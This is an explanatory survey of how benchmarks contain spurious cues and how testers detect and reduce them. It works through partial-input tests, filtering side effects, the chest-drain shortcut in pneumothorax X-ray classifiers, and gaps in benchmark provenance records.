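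### Four tests for cues

A partial-input test asks how much a model can score when part of each item is hidden. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, give the standard procedure:

1. Choose which part of the input to keep, such as the options or the hypothesis.
2. Remove everything else from the training and test items.
3. Train a new model on the reduced training items.
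4. Score it on the reduced test items and compare the result with chance.

Testers often skip the training and give an existing model the reduced items. This measures what the model can already do, but it may miss patterns that a model could learn from the benchmark. Many benchmarks have no training set, so Brown and colleagues split the test questions into five parts. They score each part with a text-only model trained on the other four, as in confident learning.

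| Benchmark | Text-only score before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench | 24.7 | 42.7 |
| CV-Bench | 47.3 | 60.3 |
| MMStar | 24.2 | 29.5 |
| MMMU | 34.2 | 33.6 |

VSI-Bench and MMStar look equally good before training, but VSI-Bench contains far more patterns that a model can learn. MMMU, a set of university-level questions with images, contains few such patterns. GPT-4o could still answer 52.3% of MMMU's multiple-choice questions without the images, probably from general knowledge.

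To test whether a model uses a suspected cue when it has the whole question, a tester can change only the cue, keep the correct answer the same, and compare the model's results on the two versions. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this in *MedQA-MM* with medical questions in which the correct option was noticeably longer or more specific than the others. They rewrote wrong options to remove the difference and ran 17 models 20 times on each version of 306 questions. Accuracy fell by 6.6 points. The models chose the rewritten options 9.5 points more often and the other wrong options 2.9 points less often, which is consistent with reliance on length. But a more specific wrong option may also be more convincing for other reasons, and the edits could have made some questions harder.

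Gu and colleagues instead replaced the image in 40 questions with one that made a wrong option correct. GPT-5's score fell from 83.3% to 51.7%. They take this as a sign that models match pictures to familiar answers without really combining picture and text. But the result also shows that GPT-5 was using the pictures. If it had kept all its old answers, it could have scored at most 16.7%, the share of questions it had previously got wrong.

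Shuffling the options separates a preference for a position from a cue in the text. Ovcharov placed the correct option in each of the four positions in turn. If a model ignores what the options say, its accuracy with the correct answer in position j equals qⱼ, the share of the time it picks that position. These shares add up to 1, so its average accuracy is

(q₁ + q₂ + q₃ + q₄) / 4 = 25%

however strongly it prefers one position. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 12% without the question when the correct option came first and 65% when it came last. Its average over the four positions was about 36%, so it had a strong preference for the last position and also recognised some correct options. GPT-5.6 had almost no preference and averaged 50%.

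Testing a model with the answer options in only one order can give misleading results. Llama 3.1 8B scored 29.2%, which is above chance, on a large subset of the exam when it was given the options without the questions. But it chose A 92% of the time, and A was correct for 29% of the questions in that subset, so favoring A would by itself give a score of 28.7%.

The remaining test uses data from another source. A model that learned its task from one dataset should do reasonably well on items that other people wrote in another way. *Mitigating Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Datasets* (2019) recommends this test for language inference, because models that exploit the annotators' habits get inflated scores on test items with the same habits. New items made by the original procedure, such as the rebuilt ImageNet test set, may contain the same cues. A lower score on outside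 data does not prove that the model used a shortcut, because the new items may be harder or may have been labeled under different rules.

### What a partial-input test can miss

High accuracy on partial inputs shows that a cue exists. Low accuracy does not show that the benchmark is free of cues, because a cue may be visible only in the complete item. Feng and colleagues demonstrated this by adding a meaningless code word to each premise and hypothesis. The two words together determined the label:

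| Word in the premise | Hypothesis contains B | Hypothesis contains D | Hypothesis contains F |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | True | Possible | False |
| C | False | True | Possible |
| E | Possible | False | True |

Every row and every column contains each label once, so a model can't learn anything about the label from just one of the words. But a model that uses both words can get every answer right without understanding either sentence.

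Similar patterns occur in real data. A classifier given only SNLI's hypotheses scored 70.1%. Adding the last noun of the premise raised its score to 74.6%, so it solved 15% of the items that had seemed free of cues. One hypothesis was "The young boy is crying," and the added noun was "camera". In the training data, captions that mention a camera often describe people smiling at it, so the classifier correctly predicted that the boy was not crying.

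The tester's model may also be too weak to find a cue. Chandak and colleagues' small model scored 23% from MMLU-Pro's answer options alone before training and 41% afterwards. A better model might find more cues, so even 41% is only a lower limit on the score they make possible.

A model's score without the image also depends on the instructions. Many testers tell the model that the image is missing and ask it to guess. Asadi and colleagues compared this with asking the original question without mentioning the missing image. On MMMU-Pro, a harder version of MMMU, GPT-5.1 did better without the warning in 23 subjects, worse in five and the same in two. A benchmark maker who asks models to guess can therefore underestimate how many questions they can answer without the image.

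Some models refuse to answer when the images are removed. GPT-4o scored 3.4% on the 175 NEJM questions without images, far below chance, mostly because it declined to answer. Declining is sensible with a patient, but it means the score doesn't show whether the questions contain cues.

A high score on partial inputs has limits as evidence too. Wang and colleagues report these average results for 13 openly available models on six medical benchmarks:

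| What the model saw | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Image, question and options | 62.6% |
| Question and options | 54.0% |
| Image and options | 43.8% |
| Options only | 29.7% |

Adding the image to the question and options raised scores by only 8.7 points, but the models may still have used the image on other items. A model that can answer from the text alone may still use the image when it has one, as a doctor would. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) also distinguishes between the existence of a cue and a model's use of it. To show that a model depends on a cue, researchers have to change the cue and check whether the answer changes.

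### Whether using a cue is a skill

Balepur and colleagues argue that it is not always a flaw when a model answers correctly from the options alone, without seeing the question. They examined the reasoning that models wrote before answering. Some of it was shallow, as when a model chose 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number. More often, the models recalled facts, ruled out impossible options or tried to work out the missing question. On ARC, when models guessed the question, their guess matched the original 83% of the time if they then chose the correct option, but only 9% of the time if they chose a wrong one.

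*BenchMarker* (2026), a tool for finding flaws in multiple-choice tests, distinguishes between using a shortcut and inferring the missing question. Given only the options styrofoam plates, motor oil, medicine and a soda can, a model might choose the can because it is the only drink, or it might infer that the question is probably about recycling. The tool reports a shortcut only if models choose correctly from the options alone but fail to reconstruct the question.

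A model's written reasoning may not reveal how it chose its answer. Balepur and colleagues ran several checks and found no sign that the reasoning was misleading, but they treat it as tentative evidence. The models may also have seen some of these public questions in training.

Their argument shows that the models have skills, but not that the benchmark measures the skill its makers intended. Whether a cue does harm depends on whether it still works where people use the model. The usual height of a refrigerator is a useful cue in a real kitchen as well as on VSI-Bench, though it can mislead a model when a refrigerator is unusually small. A model that has learned that the answer to a counting question is usually "2" benefits only on the benchmark.

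The judges' examination is a less clear case. Recognising a correct statement of the law could be useful for checking a draft contract, but a judge deciding which rule applies to a dispute doesn't get four statements to choose from. Chatbot users seldom offer options either. Raman and colleagues cite a study in which questions with answer options made up 7.2% of the tasks users gave a chatbot.

In medicine, a cue can be legitimate for one purpose and spurious for another. A fever and a cough make pneumonia more likely, and a model that helps with diagnosis should use them. But if a benchmark is meant to test whether models can read X-rays, correct answers based on the symptoms inflate the score. Wang and colleagues give the example of an arrow drawn on an image. The arrow is a fair part of the task if a doctor has marked a spot and wants an opinion on it, but not if the model has to find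 the spot itself. Similarly, a chest drain on an X-ray may be harmless or dangerous as a clue, depending on whether the patients have already been treated.

The harm can be estimated by scoring a model separately on items where the cue points to the right answer and items where it does not. If h is the share of cases in which it does, the expected accuracy is

hA₁ + (1 − h)A₀

where A₁ is the accuracy when the cue points the right way and A₀ is the accuracy when it does not. Take a model with A₁ = 95% and A₀ = 50%. On a benchmark where the cue is right for 90% of the items, it scores 90.5%. In a hospital where the cue is right for 60% of the patients, the same model is accurate 77% of the time.

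### Filtering and its side effects

Removing the items that one model can answer from partial inputs can leave cues that stronger models can use. Ovcharov removed every question for which Haiku 4.5 chose correctly in at least five of the eight orders, along with a few for which it gave too few readable answers. Without seeing the question, Haiku scored 20.4% on the remaining 8,128 items, but GPT-5.6 scored 51.5% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 49.3%.

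These models probably had not simply memorised the exam. Ovcharov hid one wrong option and asked Gemini 3.1 Pro to reproduce it. The model came very close in 8.6% of cases, but it was no better at answering those questions from the options alone than the rest.

Filtering can also create new cues. Gururangan and colleagues point out that removing every false sentence that contains "no" from SNLI would leave the word only in true and possible sentences. Models could then learn that "no" means "not false". HellaSwag is a test in which models choose the best ending for a passage, and GoldenSwag is a filtered version that leaves out many questions that models could answer from the endings alone. After training, Chandak and colleagues' model scored 93% on GoldenSwag, compared with 87% on HellaSwag.

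A partial-input score far below chance is also a bad sign. When Ovcharov had the wrong options rewritten to make them more tempting, the score without the question fell to 16.8%. A model could raise its score by avoiding the options that look most plausible.

Strict filters remove many good questions. Asadi and colleagues compared three models on three benchmarks after removing every question that any of the models had answered correctly without the image. Only 23% to 26% of the questions remained. Some were removed because of lucky guesses. If three models guess independently on five-option questions, at least one will be right on 49% of them (1 − 0.8³). *DatBench* (2026), a collection of filtered image benchmarks, allows for this by removing a multiple-choice question only if more than one of its 27 models answers it correctly.

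The questions that remain may be faulty, because a wrong reference answer helps a question pass this filter, just as it does when benchmark makers select questions that models get wrong. On MicroVQA, a set of five-option questions about microscope images, the three models scored between 61.5% and 68.8% before filtering. Afterwards they scored between 15.4% and 23.2% with the images, which is about what guessing would achieve. The models may be unable to read microscope images, or the filter may have kept mostly faulty or impossible questions.

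Wang and colleagues' filtered benchmark gives some support for the second explanation. They kept 1,000 of 4,432 medical questions, some after repairs, and reduced the score without images from well above chance to 5.2%. Of the 70 model errors they classified during development, 29 were mainly due to faults in the question or data. The models also did slightly better without the question text (28.5%) than with it (26.6%), perhaps because the filter favoured questions whose text points to a wrong answer.

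Asadi and colleagues report that filtering changed the ranking on two of the three benchmarks. In both cases GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro swapped places, but the new gaps between them are only about five and ten questions. The swaps are therefore weak evidence that the original rankings were wrong.

Benchmark makers can check whether a filter does more than shrink the test by comparing it with random removal. Brown and colleagues used hand-written rules to remove 54% of VSI-Bench's questions. The model they had trained on similar questions then gained 16.7 points from seeing the videos, up from 12.4. Removing the same number of questions at random left the gain at 12.4. The filter worked, but it also changed what the benchmark covers. Among questions about relative direction, it removed 85.7% of the medium-difficulty ones and only 2.3% of the easy ones. The team therefore released the filtered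 version as a separate test.

Even careful filtering leaves some questions that models can answer without the image. MMStar's developers removed questions that models could answer without images and reviewed the rest by hand. Degtiarev and colleagues found that three models were as accurate without the image as with it on 20.2% of the remaining questions. Randomly shuffling the results between questions gave 17.0%, so most of this was coincidence. The excess of 3.2 percentage points was concentrated in mathematics and science, where a model can most easily use knowledge in place of the image.

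### Other remedies

Gururangan and colleagues suggest balancing a cue across the labels instead of deleting the items that contain it. If "no" appears equally often in true, possible and false sentences, the word alone doesn't help a model predict the label. The benchmark also keeps its ordinary examples of negation, which models need to understand. However, this method only works for cues that benchmark developers already know about.

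Writing harder wrong options is less reliable. Raman and colleagues found that most models gained less from MMLU-Pro's options than from MMLU's, but reasoning models could still exploit them. *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (2026) proposes mixing each question's options with plausible answers to neighbouring questions. A model then has to work out which answer belongs to which question, and true statements stand out less.

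Removing the answer options eliminates any cues they contain. Chandak and colleagues have the model answer in its own words, then use a second model to decide whether the answer matches the reference. On a set of mathematics problems, even a small grading model agreed almost perfectly with a reliable automatic check (0.97 on Scott's π, an agreement measure similar to kappa). Ordinary multiple-choice scoring reached only 0.26, mainly because it gave models credit for problems they could not solve without the options.

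This method brings back the difficulty of judging differently worded answers, and many existing questions don't make sense without their options. Raman and colleagues dropped questions that contained phrases such as "which of the following" or were not complete sentences, leaving only 7,130 of MMLU-Pro's 12,032 questions.

For images, question writers can work from the picture instead of from existing text. *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026) rewrote questions in several ways and found that those written directly from the image were the hardest. Openly available models could also answer very few of the new questions without the image, which is stronger evidence than difficulty alone that the questions depend on it.

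None of these remedies removes cues that nobody has thought to look for. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend publishing the full score alongside the scores a model gets without the image and with only the answer options. If a new model gains ten points on the full test and nine without the images, readers can see that it has probably not become much better at interpreting them.

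## The chest X-ray classifier that relied on chest drains

A pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, occurs when air gets into the space between the lung and the chest wall. Injuries, infections and medical procedures can cause one, and some occur spontaneously. *Chest X-ray in Emergency Radiology* warns that, without treatment, some forms end in failure of the circulation and the lungs. According to *Searching for pneumothorax in x-ray images using autoencoded deep features*, the American College of Radiology counts pneumothorax among the findings that should reach the treating doctors within minutes.

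A common treatment is a chest drain, a tube that lets the air out. A drain is easy to see on an X-ray, and it usually means that somebody has already found and treated the pneumothorax. Automatic detection would therefore most help patients who don't have a drain. In *Pneumothorax detection in chest radiographs*, Rueckel, Huemmer and colleagues (2021) found that X-rays with a pneumothorax at a Munich university hospital waited an hour and a half on average for a radiologist's report. An experienced radiologist needs only a minute or two to read one. Software could move urgent X-rays to the front of the queue, but if it responded mainly to drains, it would mostly move forward patients who had already been treated.

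### The 2019 audit

In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) found this problem in a classifier that another researcher, John Zech, had trained on ChestX-ray14 to reproduce the well-known classifier CheXNet. Zech's classifier was a DenseNet-121, a common type of neural network for images.

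Oakden-Rayner, a radiologist, looked through the images the classifier got wrong and noticed that many of the missed pneumothoraces had no drain. Oakden-Rayner then labelled the pneumothorax cases in the test set by whether they had a drain, and 80% did. The classifier's AUC was 0.87 for all cases, 0.94 for those with drains and 0.77 for those without.

The positive predictive value was 0.90 with drains and 0.60 without, but this difference is weaker evidence of a shortcut. Pneumothorax is much more common among patients with drains, which by itself raises the positive predictive value. For example, a classifier might detect 80% of pneumothoraces and wrongly flag 10% of other images, whether or not there is a drain. If half of the images with drains and 16% of those without show a pneumothorax, its positive predictive values would be 0.89 and 0.60.

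The researchers compared the classifier's results on two groups of test cases. They did not retrain it. Eriksson and colleagues, in their review, and many others mistakenly report that the researchers removed images with drains from the training data and that the classifier then got worse.

Training without drain images would instead test whether a model can learn to recognise a pneumothorax when it has no drain to rely on. *Deep Learning-based Diagnosis and Localization of Pneumothorax on Portable Supine Chest X-ray* excluded such images and reported AUCs above 0.94. It also used different data and marked the pneumothorax in the images, so its results are not comparable with 0.77, but they suggest that a classifier can do well without drains.

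### A detector that sees only drains

Software that detected only chest drains could also reach an AUC of 0.87 on such a test. Suppose it gives a score of 1 to every image with a drain and 0 to every other image. Drains are present in 80% of the positives (images with a pneumothorax) and, we assume, in 5% of the negatives (images without a pneumothorax). In the AUC, a tie between a positive and a negative counts as half a win.

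| Positive image | Negative image | Share of pairs | Detector's AUC on these pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drain | No drain | 76% | 1 |
| Drain | Drain | 4% | 0.5 |
| No drain | No drain | 19% | 0.5 |
| No drain | Drain | 1% | 0 |

The overall AUC is 0.76 + 0.02 + 0.095 + 0, or 0.875. Among images without drains it is 0.5, the same as guessing.

If p is the share of positives with drains and q the share of negatives with drains, the detector's AUC is

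(1 + p − q) / 2

Before testing any model, a benchmark maker who has labelled the drains can calculate the score a classifier could get using only the presence of a drain.

The real classifier must have responded to something besides drains. On positives without drains, it had an AUC of 0.77 against the full mix of negatives, whereas the imaginary drain detector would have had only 0.475. The real classifier may have detected the collapsed lung itself, or other signs that often accompany a pneumothorax, such as broken ribs or air under the skin. The study is still good evidence that it depended heavily on drains.

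### AUCs that do not add up

The three published AUCs do not quite fit together. If the same negatives are used for both groups of positives, the overall AUC has to be a weighted average:

A = wA₁ + (1 − w)A₀

Here w is the share of positives with drains, A₁ is the AUC for positives with drains and A₀ is the AUC for those without. The published figures give 0.8 × 0.94 + 0.2 × 0.77 = 0.906, and rounding cannot explain the difference between that and 0.87.

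Oakden-Rayner and colleagues do not state which negatives they used for each figure. They may have compared positives with drains only with negatives with drains, and positives without drains only with negatives without drains. That would make the mismatch harder to explain, because a classifier that relies on drains does best when comparing a positive with a drain to a negative without one. Those pairs would count only towards the overall AUC and should raise it. The figures would fit if about 59% of the positives had drains instead of 80%. Alternatively, the overall AUC may come from a different set of images.

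### Other explanations for the gap

Even a gap of 17 points does not prove reliance on drains, because untreated cases might be harder for other reasons. They could be smaller, for example, since doctors may watch a small pneumothorax instead of draining it. Figures in *Feature Quality and Adaptability of Medical Foundation Models* (Li, Dapamede and colleagues, 2025) count against this explanation. The paper used SIIM-ACR, a set of images from ChestX-ray14 on which people had outlined each pneumothorax. Tubes were present in 77% of the smallest quarter of cases and 71% of the largest quarter, so the untreated cases were, if anything, slightly larger.

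Wrong labels are a more serious possibility. ChestX-ray14 has many label errors, and Oakden-Rayner and colleagues expected the labels to be more accurate for images with drains. If some of the untreated cases labelled positive had no pneumothorax, the classifier would have ranked them above the negatives only about half the time, for an AUC of about 0.5 on those cases. About 39% of the untreated cases would have to be mislabelled to lower the AUC from 0.94 to 0.77. That is a lot, even for this dataset, but label errors could easily account for part of the gap.

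Rueckel and colleagues' test largely avoids both problems. People checked 3,062 X-rays by hand and recorded the size of each pneumothorax, as well as tubes in the negatives. Among patients with a pneumothorax on one side, 75% had a tube, and the share was similar at every size. Only 13% of the negatives had one. By the formula above, a detector that relied only on tubes would have an AUC of 0.81. The established algorithms, trained on public datasets without outlines of the pneumothorax, reached at most 0.778.

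The team also varied the negatives. One of its prototypes, Algorithm 1, had AUCs of up to 0.86 when separating treated cases from negatives without tubes, but it could not distinguish untreated cases from negatives with tubes. Reliance on tubes can explain this drop, while size and label errors cannot easily do so.

In *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022), Jiménez-Sánchez, Juodelyte and colleagues repeated the original comparison with new models. They trained the models on up to 24,000 images from CheXpert and tested them on both CheXpert and ChestX-ray14. Each test had 300 positives and 300 negatives, and none of the negatives had drains.

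| Classifier and test data | AUC with drains | AUC without drains |
|---|---|---|
| Oakden-Rayner and colleagues, ChestX-ray14 | 0.94 | 0.77 |
| Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues, CheXpert | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues, ChestX-ray14 | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| Rueckel and colleagues, Algorithm 1, Munich | 0.77 | 0.60 |

More training data raised the scores but barely narrowed the gap. On ChestX-ray14, the gap was 17 points with 4,000 training images and about 16 with 24,000.

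### Hidden stratification

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues call the general problem hidden stratification. A class such as "pneumothorax" contains subgroups that nobody has labelled, and a model may do much worse on one of them. A model's average score hides this if the subgroup is small. The team expected models to do worse on subgroups that are rare, have inaccurate class labels, are hard to see, or lack a spurious cue that the rest of the class has. They tried three ways of finding such subgroups, which need new labels only for the test set, if at all.

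Schema completion means deciding in advance which subgroups matter and labelling them. The team did this for a hip fracture classifier with an AUC of 0.994, which detected 98.1% of all fractures but only 90.0% of the subtle ones. The method works only for subgroups that somebody has thought of, and labelling every possible one would take far too long.

Error auditing means looking through a model's mistakes for a pattern, which is how Oakden-Rayner noticed the drains. It takes less labelling, but the auditor has to recognise the pattern, and a rare subgroup may produce too few mistakes for the auditor to notice one.

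In algorithmic measurement, software does the first step. The team used k-means, a standard clustering method, to group the positive images by the classifier's internal description of each one. They then compared clusters with high and low error rates. On ChestX-ray14, 17% of the images in the high-error cluster had drains, compared with 84% in the low-error cluster. Someone looking at the two clusters would probably have noticed the difference.

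Clustering can miss even a large difference in performance, as it did on MURA, the set of upper-limb X-rays. A classifier there had an AUC of 0.98 on images with metal hardware and 0.76 on those with worn joints, but the clusters did not separate the two groups well. Hardware appeared in 29% of one cluster and 26% of the other, and worn joints in 12% and 8%.

*Recommendations on compiling test datasets for evaluating artificial intelligence solutions in pathology* advises test makers to label relevant subgroups in their data, and describes subgroup results as an important requirement for approval by the US Food and Drug Administration. For a pneumothorax detector, the most useful subgroup result comes from comparing images with and without a pneumothorax, all without drains, because these resemble patients who have not yet been treated.

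### A commercial system that passed

In *Do comprehensive deep learning algorithms suffer from hidden stratification?*, Seah, Tang and colleagues (2021) made that comparison for Annalise CXR, a product sold to hospitals. Three specialist radiologists labelled 2,557 X-ray studies, with access to earlier and later images and to CT reports. For ordinary ("simple") pneumothorax, the AUC was 0.981 on the whole test set and 0.986 on studies without drains.

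The developers had trained the system to detect 124 findings, including drains. Seah and colleagues think this is why it did not confuse a drain with a pneumothorax. They point out that its performance dropped most, to 0.968, for patients who were not upright, which was the only one of the four tested subgroups that the developers had not labelled in training. This is weak support for their explanation, because a pneumothorax is also harder to see when the patient is lying down.

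The company funded the study and employed most of its authors, but Oakden-Rayner, a co-author, declared no competing interest. Only 65 simple cases had no drain, and the test data came from the same population as the training data. Still, a sample of this size would probably have revealed a large dependence on drains, so the result is fair evidence that the shortcut is avoidable, at least on data like the training data.

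### Foundation models

Developers of newer systems often start from a foundation model, which is a large model trained on many images, and adapt it to a particular task. Li and colleagues tested eight of these models on detecting pneumothorax. They first left each model unchanged and trained only a simple classifier on its output. The AUCs ranged from 0.870 to 0.964, which looks excellent.

Li and colleagues then examined the smallest quarter of pneumothoraces. One model, MedImageInsight, detected 96.7% of them when a tube was present. The researchers report that all eight models did no better than guessing on small cases without a tube. After fine-tuning, which trained the whole of each model for the task, MedImageInsight detected 72.0% of these cases and Ark+, the model with the highest overall AUC, detected 58.6%.

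These are sensitivities, which depend on the cut-off, so they alone cannot show how well a model separates sick from healthy patients. But Li and colleagues also had the models outline the pneumothorax. On small cases, the outlines were poor with or without a tube. The models could correctly classify an image with a tube without being able to locate the air, as expected if they were responding to the tube.

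Sourget, Restrepo and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays*, tested six models that had learned by matching X-rays with text. They measured the trade-off between sensitivity and positive predictive value, adjusted for how common pneumothorax was in each test. Five of the six models did better on X-rays with chest drains than on those without. The exception, CXR-CLIP, had an AUC of only 0.45 for pneumothorax on another dataset, so its performance had little room to fall when drains were absent.

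One of the five, MedCLIP, later looked much less dependent on drains. Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026), in *Look What the Probes Dragged In!*, trained a simple classifier on its output and found AUCs of 0.840 with drains and 0.812 without, but poor drain labels may explain the small gap.

### Who labels the drains

ChestX-ray14 came without drain labels, so anyone who wants to test for the shortcut has to add them. Damgaard, Eriksen and colleagues (2023) showed in *Augmenting Chest X-ray Datasets with Non-Expert Annotations* that non-experts can do this. Two team members with no medical background studied guides to chest drains and then labelled 3,543 images from the pneumothorax class. A drain detector trained on their labels had AUCs between 0.90 and 0.93 against a radiologist's labels.

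Those labels cover only positives. To label the negatives, Sourget and colleagues trained a detector on the positives and ran it on the rest, and Pedersen and colleagues reused the results. According to these labels, 46% of the negatives in the test set had drains. In SIIM-ACR, whose images come from the same collection, the figure is 11%. The two sets contain different patients, but such a large difference suggests that the detector often mistook something else for a drain. It also missed drains in three of the five images that Pedersen and colleagues examined closely. Mixing up images with and without drains usually shrinks the measured gap between the two groups.

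The share of positives with drains is also in question. In *Slicing Through Bias*, Olesen, Weng and colleagues (2024) report drains in 49.5% of the men and 42.8% of the women in a sample of ChestX-ray14's pneumothorax cases, far below the 80% in the original study. They cite the discrepancy as a reason for caution. In Pedersen and colleagues' test set, the share is 63%, which would make the weighted average of the original AUCs 0.88, close to the published 0.87. The 80% figure is therefore a likely source of the mismatch, although this does not prove it wrong, because the studies used different images.

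### The gap between men and women

Several studies had found that pneumothorax classifiers work better for one sex than the other, even after training on equal numbers of men and women. Olesen and colleagues found that chest drains explain most of this difference, at least in CheXpert, whereas researchers had previously suspected anatomy.

The researchers grouped the images on which their classifier did unusually well or badly, and found that the groups differed in how many drains they contained. The classifier was also more confident that a patient had a pneumothorax when the image showed a drain. This was true for both sexes, and for patients with and without a pneumothorax. Drains were about equally common among men and women with a pneumothorax (50.5% and 50.2%), but among patients without one, 23.0% of the men had a drain, compared with 14.7% of the women. A classifier that relies on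 drains will therefore raise more false alarms in men. If it used only drains, its AUC would be 0.64 for men and 0.68 for women, by the formula for the imaginary detector.

Olesen and colleagues tested the explanation by equalising the share of drains in men and women. The difference in AUC was highly significant before this change (p < 0.001) but not significant after it (p > 0.1), though this does not rule out a small remaining difference. In ChestX-ray14, men with a pneumothorax were more likely than women with one to have a drain, which would favour men. This may help explain why earlier studies disagreed about which sex classifiers performed worse on.

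The same method revealed a possible new shortcut for atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung. Among patients without atelectasis, heart monitor cables appeared in 95% of the X-rays sampled from the group where the classifier did worst and 10% of those sampled from the group where it did best.

### Reducing the reliance on drains

To focus the model on the pneumothorax itself, Rueckel and colleagues trained Algorithm 2 on images on which people had traced the outlines of pneumothoraces. The AUC rose to 0.892 with tubes and 0.831 without, and the gap fell from 17 points to 6. Most of the remaining gap came from pneumothoraces under 1 cm, many of which had been too small to trace. But Algorithm 2 was also trained on images from more hospitals, including a few images from the hospital that supplied the test, so the outlines may not explain all of the improvement.

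Tracing doesn't require anyone to know the cue beforehand. A model that learns where the pneumothorax is should rely less on drains, monitor cables and anything else outside the outline. But tracing thousands of images takes experts a lot of time.

Kina and Petersen (2026), in *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, instead correct the scores of a finished model. They reason that a model trained on data where most patients with drains have a pneumothorax learns to start from a high probability whenever it sees a drain. The remedy is to convert each score to what it would be if pneumothorax were equally common in both groups:

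r′ = (π*/π)r / [(π*/π)r + ((1 − π*)/(1 − π))(1 − r)]

Here r is the original score, π is the share of images in that group (drain or no drain) that show a pneumothorax, and π* is the common share for both groups. Suppose π is 75% with drains and 25% without, and π* is 50%. A healthy patient with a drain gets a score of 0.6, and an untreated patient with a pneumothorax gets 0.4, so the model ranks them in the wrong order. After the correction the scores are 0.33 and 0.67. (In practice Kina and Petersen fit a separate correction curve for each group, with the same aim.)

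They trained a DenseNet-121 on CheXpert images selected so that drains were common in positives and rare in negatives. The AUC was 0.995 when the positives had drains and the negatives did not. It fell to 0.23 when untreated positives were compared with negatives that had drains, which means the model usually ranked the negatives higher. The correction brought both figures to 0.73, so the model must have learned something about the lungs that its reliance on drains had hidden.

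The correction can also go too far. With MedImageInsight, the AUC on the misleading pairs rose from 0.64 to 0.89, while the AUC on the helpful pairs fell from 0.90 to 0.73, so a drain now counted as evidence against a pneumothorax. The method also requires knowing whether each new patient has a drain. The test sets had only 100 images each, and another classifier had supplied most of the CheXpert drain labels.

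In *From Clinical Intent to Clinical Model*, Zhao, Cornejo Merodio and colleagues (2026) had an AI coding agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 build a pneumothorax classifier. A clinician warned the agent about chest drains and asked for a model that did not depend on them. The agent proposed training a drain detector on Damgaard and colleagues' labels. The agent then balanced the training images by drain and diagnosis, and penalised the model for retaining information about drains.

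The partial correlation that the team used to measure dependence on drains fell from 0.53 to 0.07. More importantly for patients, the AUC on images without drains was higher on every test set than that of a model built without the clinician's advice. It rose from 0.817 to 0.861 on SIIM-ACR, from 0.873 to 0.963 on the public dataset VinDr-CXR, and from 0.701 to 0.898 on images from a hospital in Nagoya. The last two are the better tests because SIIM-ACR's images come from the collection on which the model was trained.

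The improved model is still far from a safe substitute for a radiologist. At its default cut-off, it detects about 68% of pneumothoraces in patients without drains and 55% in patients with them. In its instructions for users, the agent advises against relying on the model for patients who already have a drain.

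## Missing records of where a benchmark came from

ChestX-ray14 lacks drain labels, and Rafferty and Rajan point out that neither the radiologists' reports behind the dataset nor the programs that turned them into labels are public. An outsider who finds a clear lung labelled "pneumonia" therefore can't tell whether the software misread the report, the radiologist made a mistake, or the patient had a pneumonia that the image does not show.

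A benchmark's provenance is the record of where its items and reference answers came from, who made them, how and when, and what has changed since. Eriksson and colleagues found repeated complaints in the literature that this history is hard to trace. They link the problem partly to machine learning researchers getting more credit for a new model than for careful work on a dataset.

### What the record should contain

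| Part of the record | What it should state | What nobody can check without it |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Where each item and answer came from, and when it was first public | Whether the copy matches the original, and whether a model could have trained on it |
| Selection rule | Which candidate items the makers kept, and why | How far selection concentrated errors, and which wider set of questions the score applies to |
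| Annotators | Who supplied the answers, with what expertise | Whether they could have known the answer |
| Instructions | The exact wording and examples the annotators saw | Whether an odd label is a slip or follows a rule, and whether the examples planted a cue |
| Agreement | Each annotator's separate answer | Which items are disputed |
| Known faults | Errors and gaps that users or makers have found | Whether a known fault explains a model's failure |
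| Licence | Which uses the owner permits | Whether others may adapt the data or publish a corrected copy |
| Version history | What changed, and when | Whether two scores come from the same test |

One MMLU question asks which of four qualities is not "listed" as a criterion for choosing an opinion leader to recruit for a public relations campaign. The options are reputation, impact, familiarity with the subject and the ability to reach people, and the answer key says familiarity. Land and Bikel note that books on public relations commonly list all four. The answer depends on one particular book. Because the question does not name it, even an expert can only guess, and no one can quickly check the key.

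A benchmark's source also affects what its scores mean. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics exam that students take without calculators. Its problems use numbers chosen to keep the arithmetic easy, so a high score does not predict how well a model handles larger numbers. Users can allow for this only if they know the questions came from such an exam.

When software rather than a human annotator supplies the labels, Rafferty and Rajan recommend stating the program's name, version and rules, and how it treats uncertain findings. They also want dataset makers to describe the scanners and image processing, which most public chest X-ray datasets don't do. In their experiment, a model learned to tell which of several datasets an X-ray came from with near-perfect accuracy. The images must therefore carry traces of their origin that a classifier could use as a spurious cue,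 and those traces are hard to identify without records of the equipment and processing.

A missing licence can block the release of a corrected benchmark. *AI Competitions and Benchmarks* (2024), a guide to dataset development, advises anyone who reuses data for a new purpose to check that the licence allows it. If a dataset has no stated licence, a team that has corrected a hundred of its labels may not know whether it can share the result.

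### An error inherited through reuse

SciBench, a set of university science problems, has a calculus question about a hawk that drops its prey from a height of 180 metres. The prey falls along the curve y = 180 − x²/45, and the question asks for the length of its path. It lands at x = 90, so the length is

L = ∫₀⁹⁰ √(1 + (2x/45)²) dx ≈ 209.1 metres

SciBench has this answer. Land and Bikel traced the problem to MMLU-Pro, which converted it into a multiple-choice question with ten options, using a language model to write the wrong ones. The answer key there is option B, 198.7 metres. The correct length is still listed as option F, but a model that chooses it loses the mark.

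JudgeBench, which tests whether a model can pick the better of two replies, then took the question from MMLU-Pro. Its makers collected several replies to each question from GPT-4o, used a program to compare them with the answer key, and kept only questions with at least one matching and one non-matching reply. For the hawk question, one reply gave 198.7 and the other 202.7. Both set up the right integral but miscalculated it. JudgeBench counts the first reply as better because it matches the key, although the second is closer to the truth. Another language model rechecked the replies, but only to catch answers that the program had misread because of their format.

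JudgeBench holds its own copy of the question and its own label, so it would stay the same if MMLU-Pro's maintainers changed the key from B to F. JudgeBench's maintainers might never hear of the change. If they did, they would have to drop the pair or collect new replies, because neither reply is correct with F as the key.

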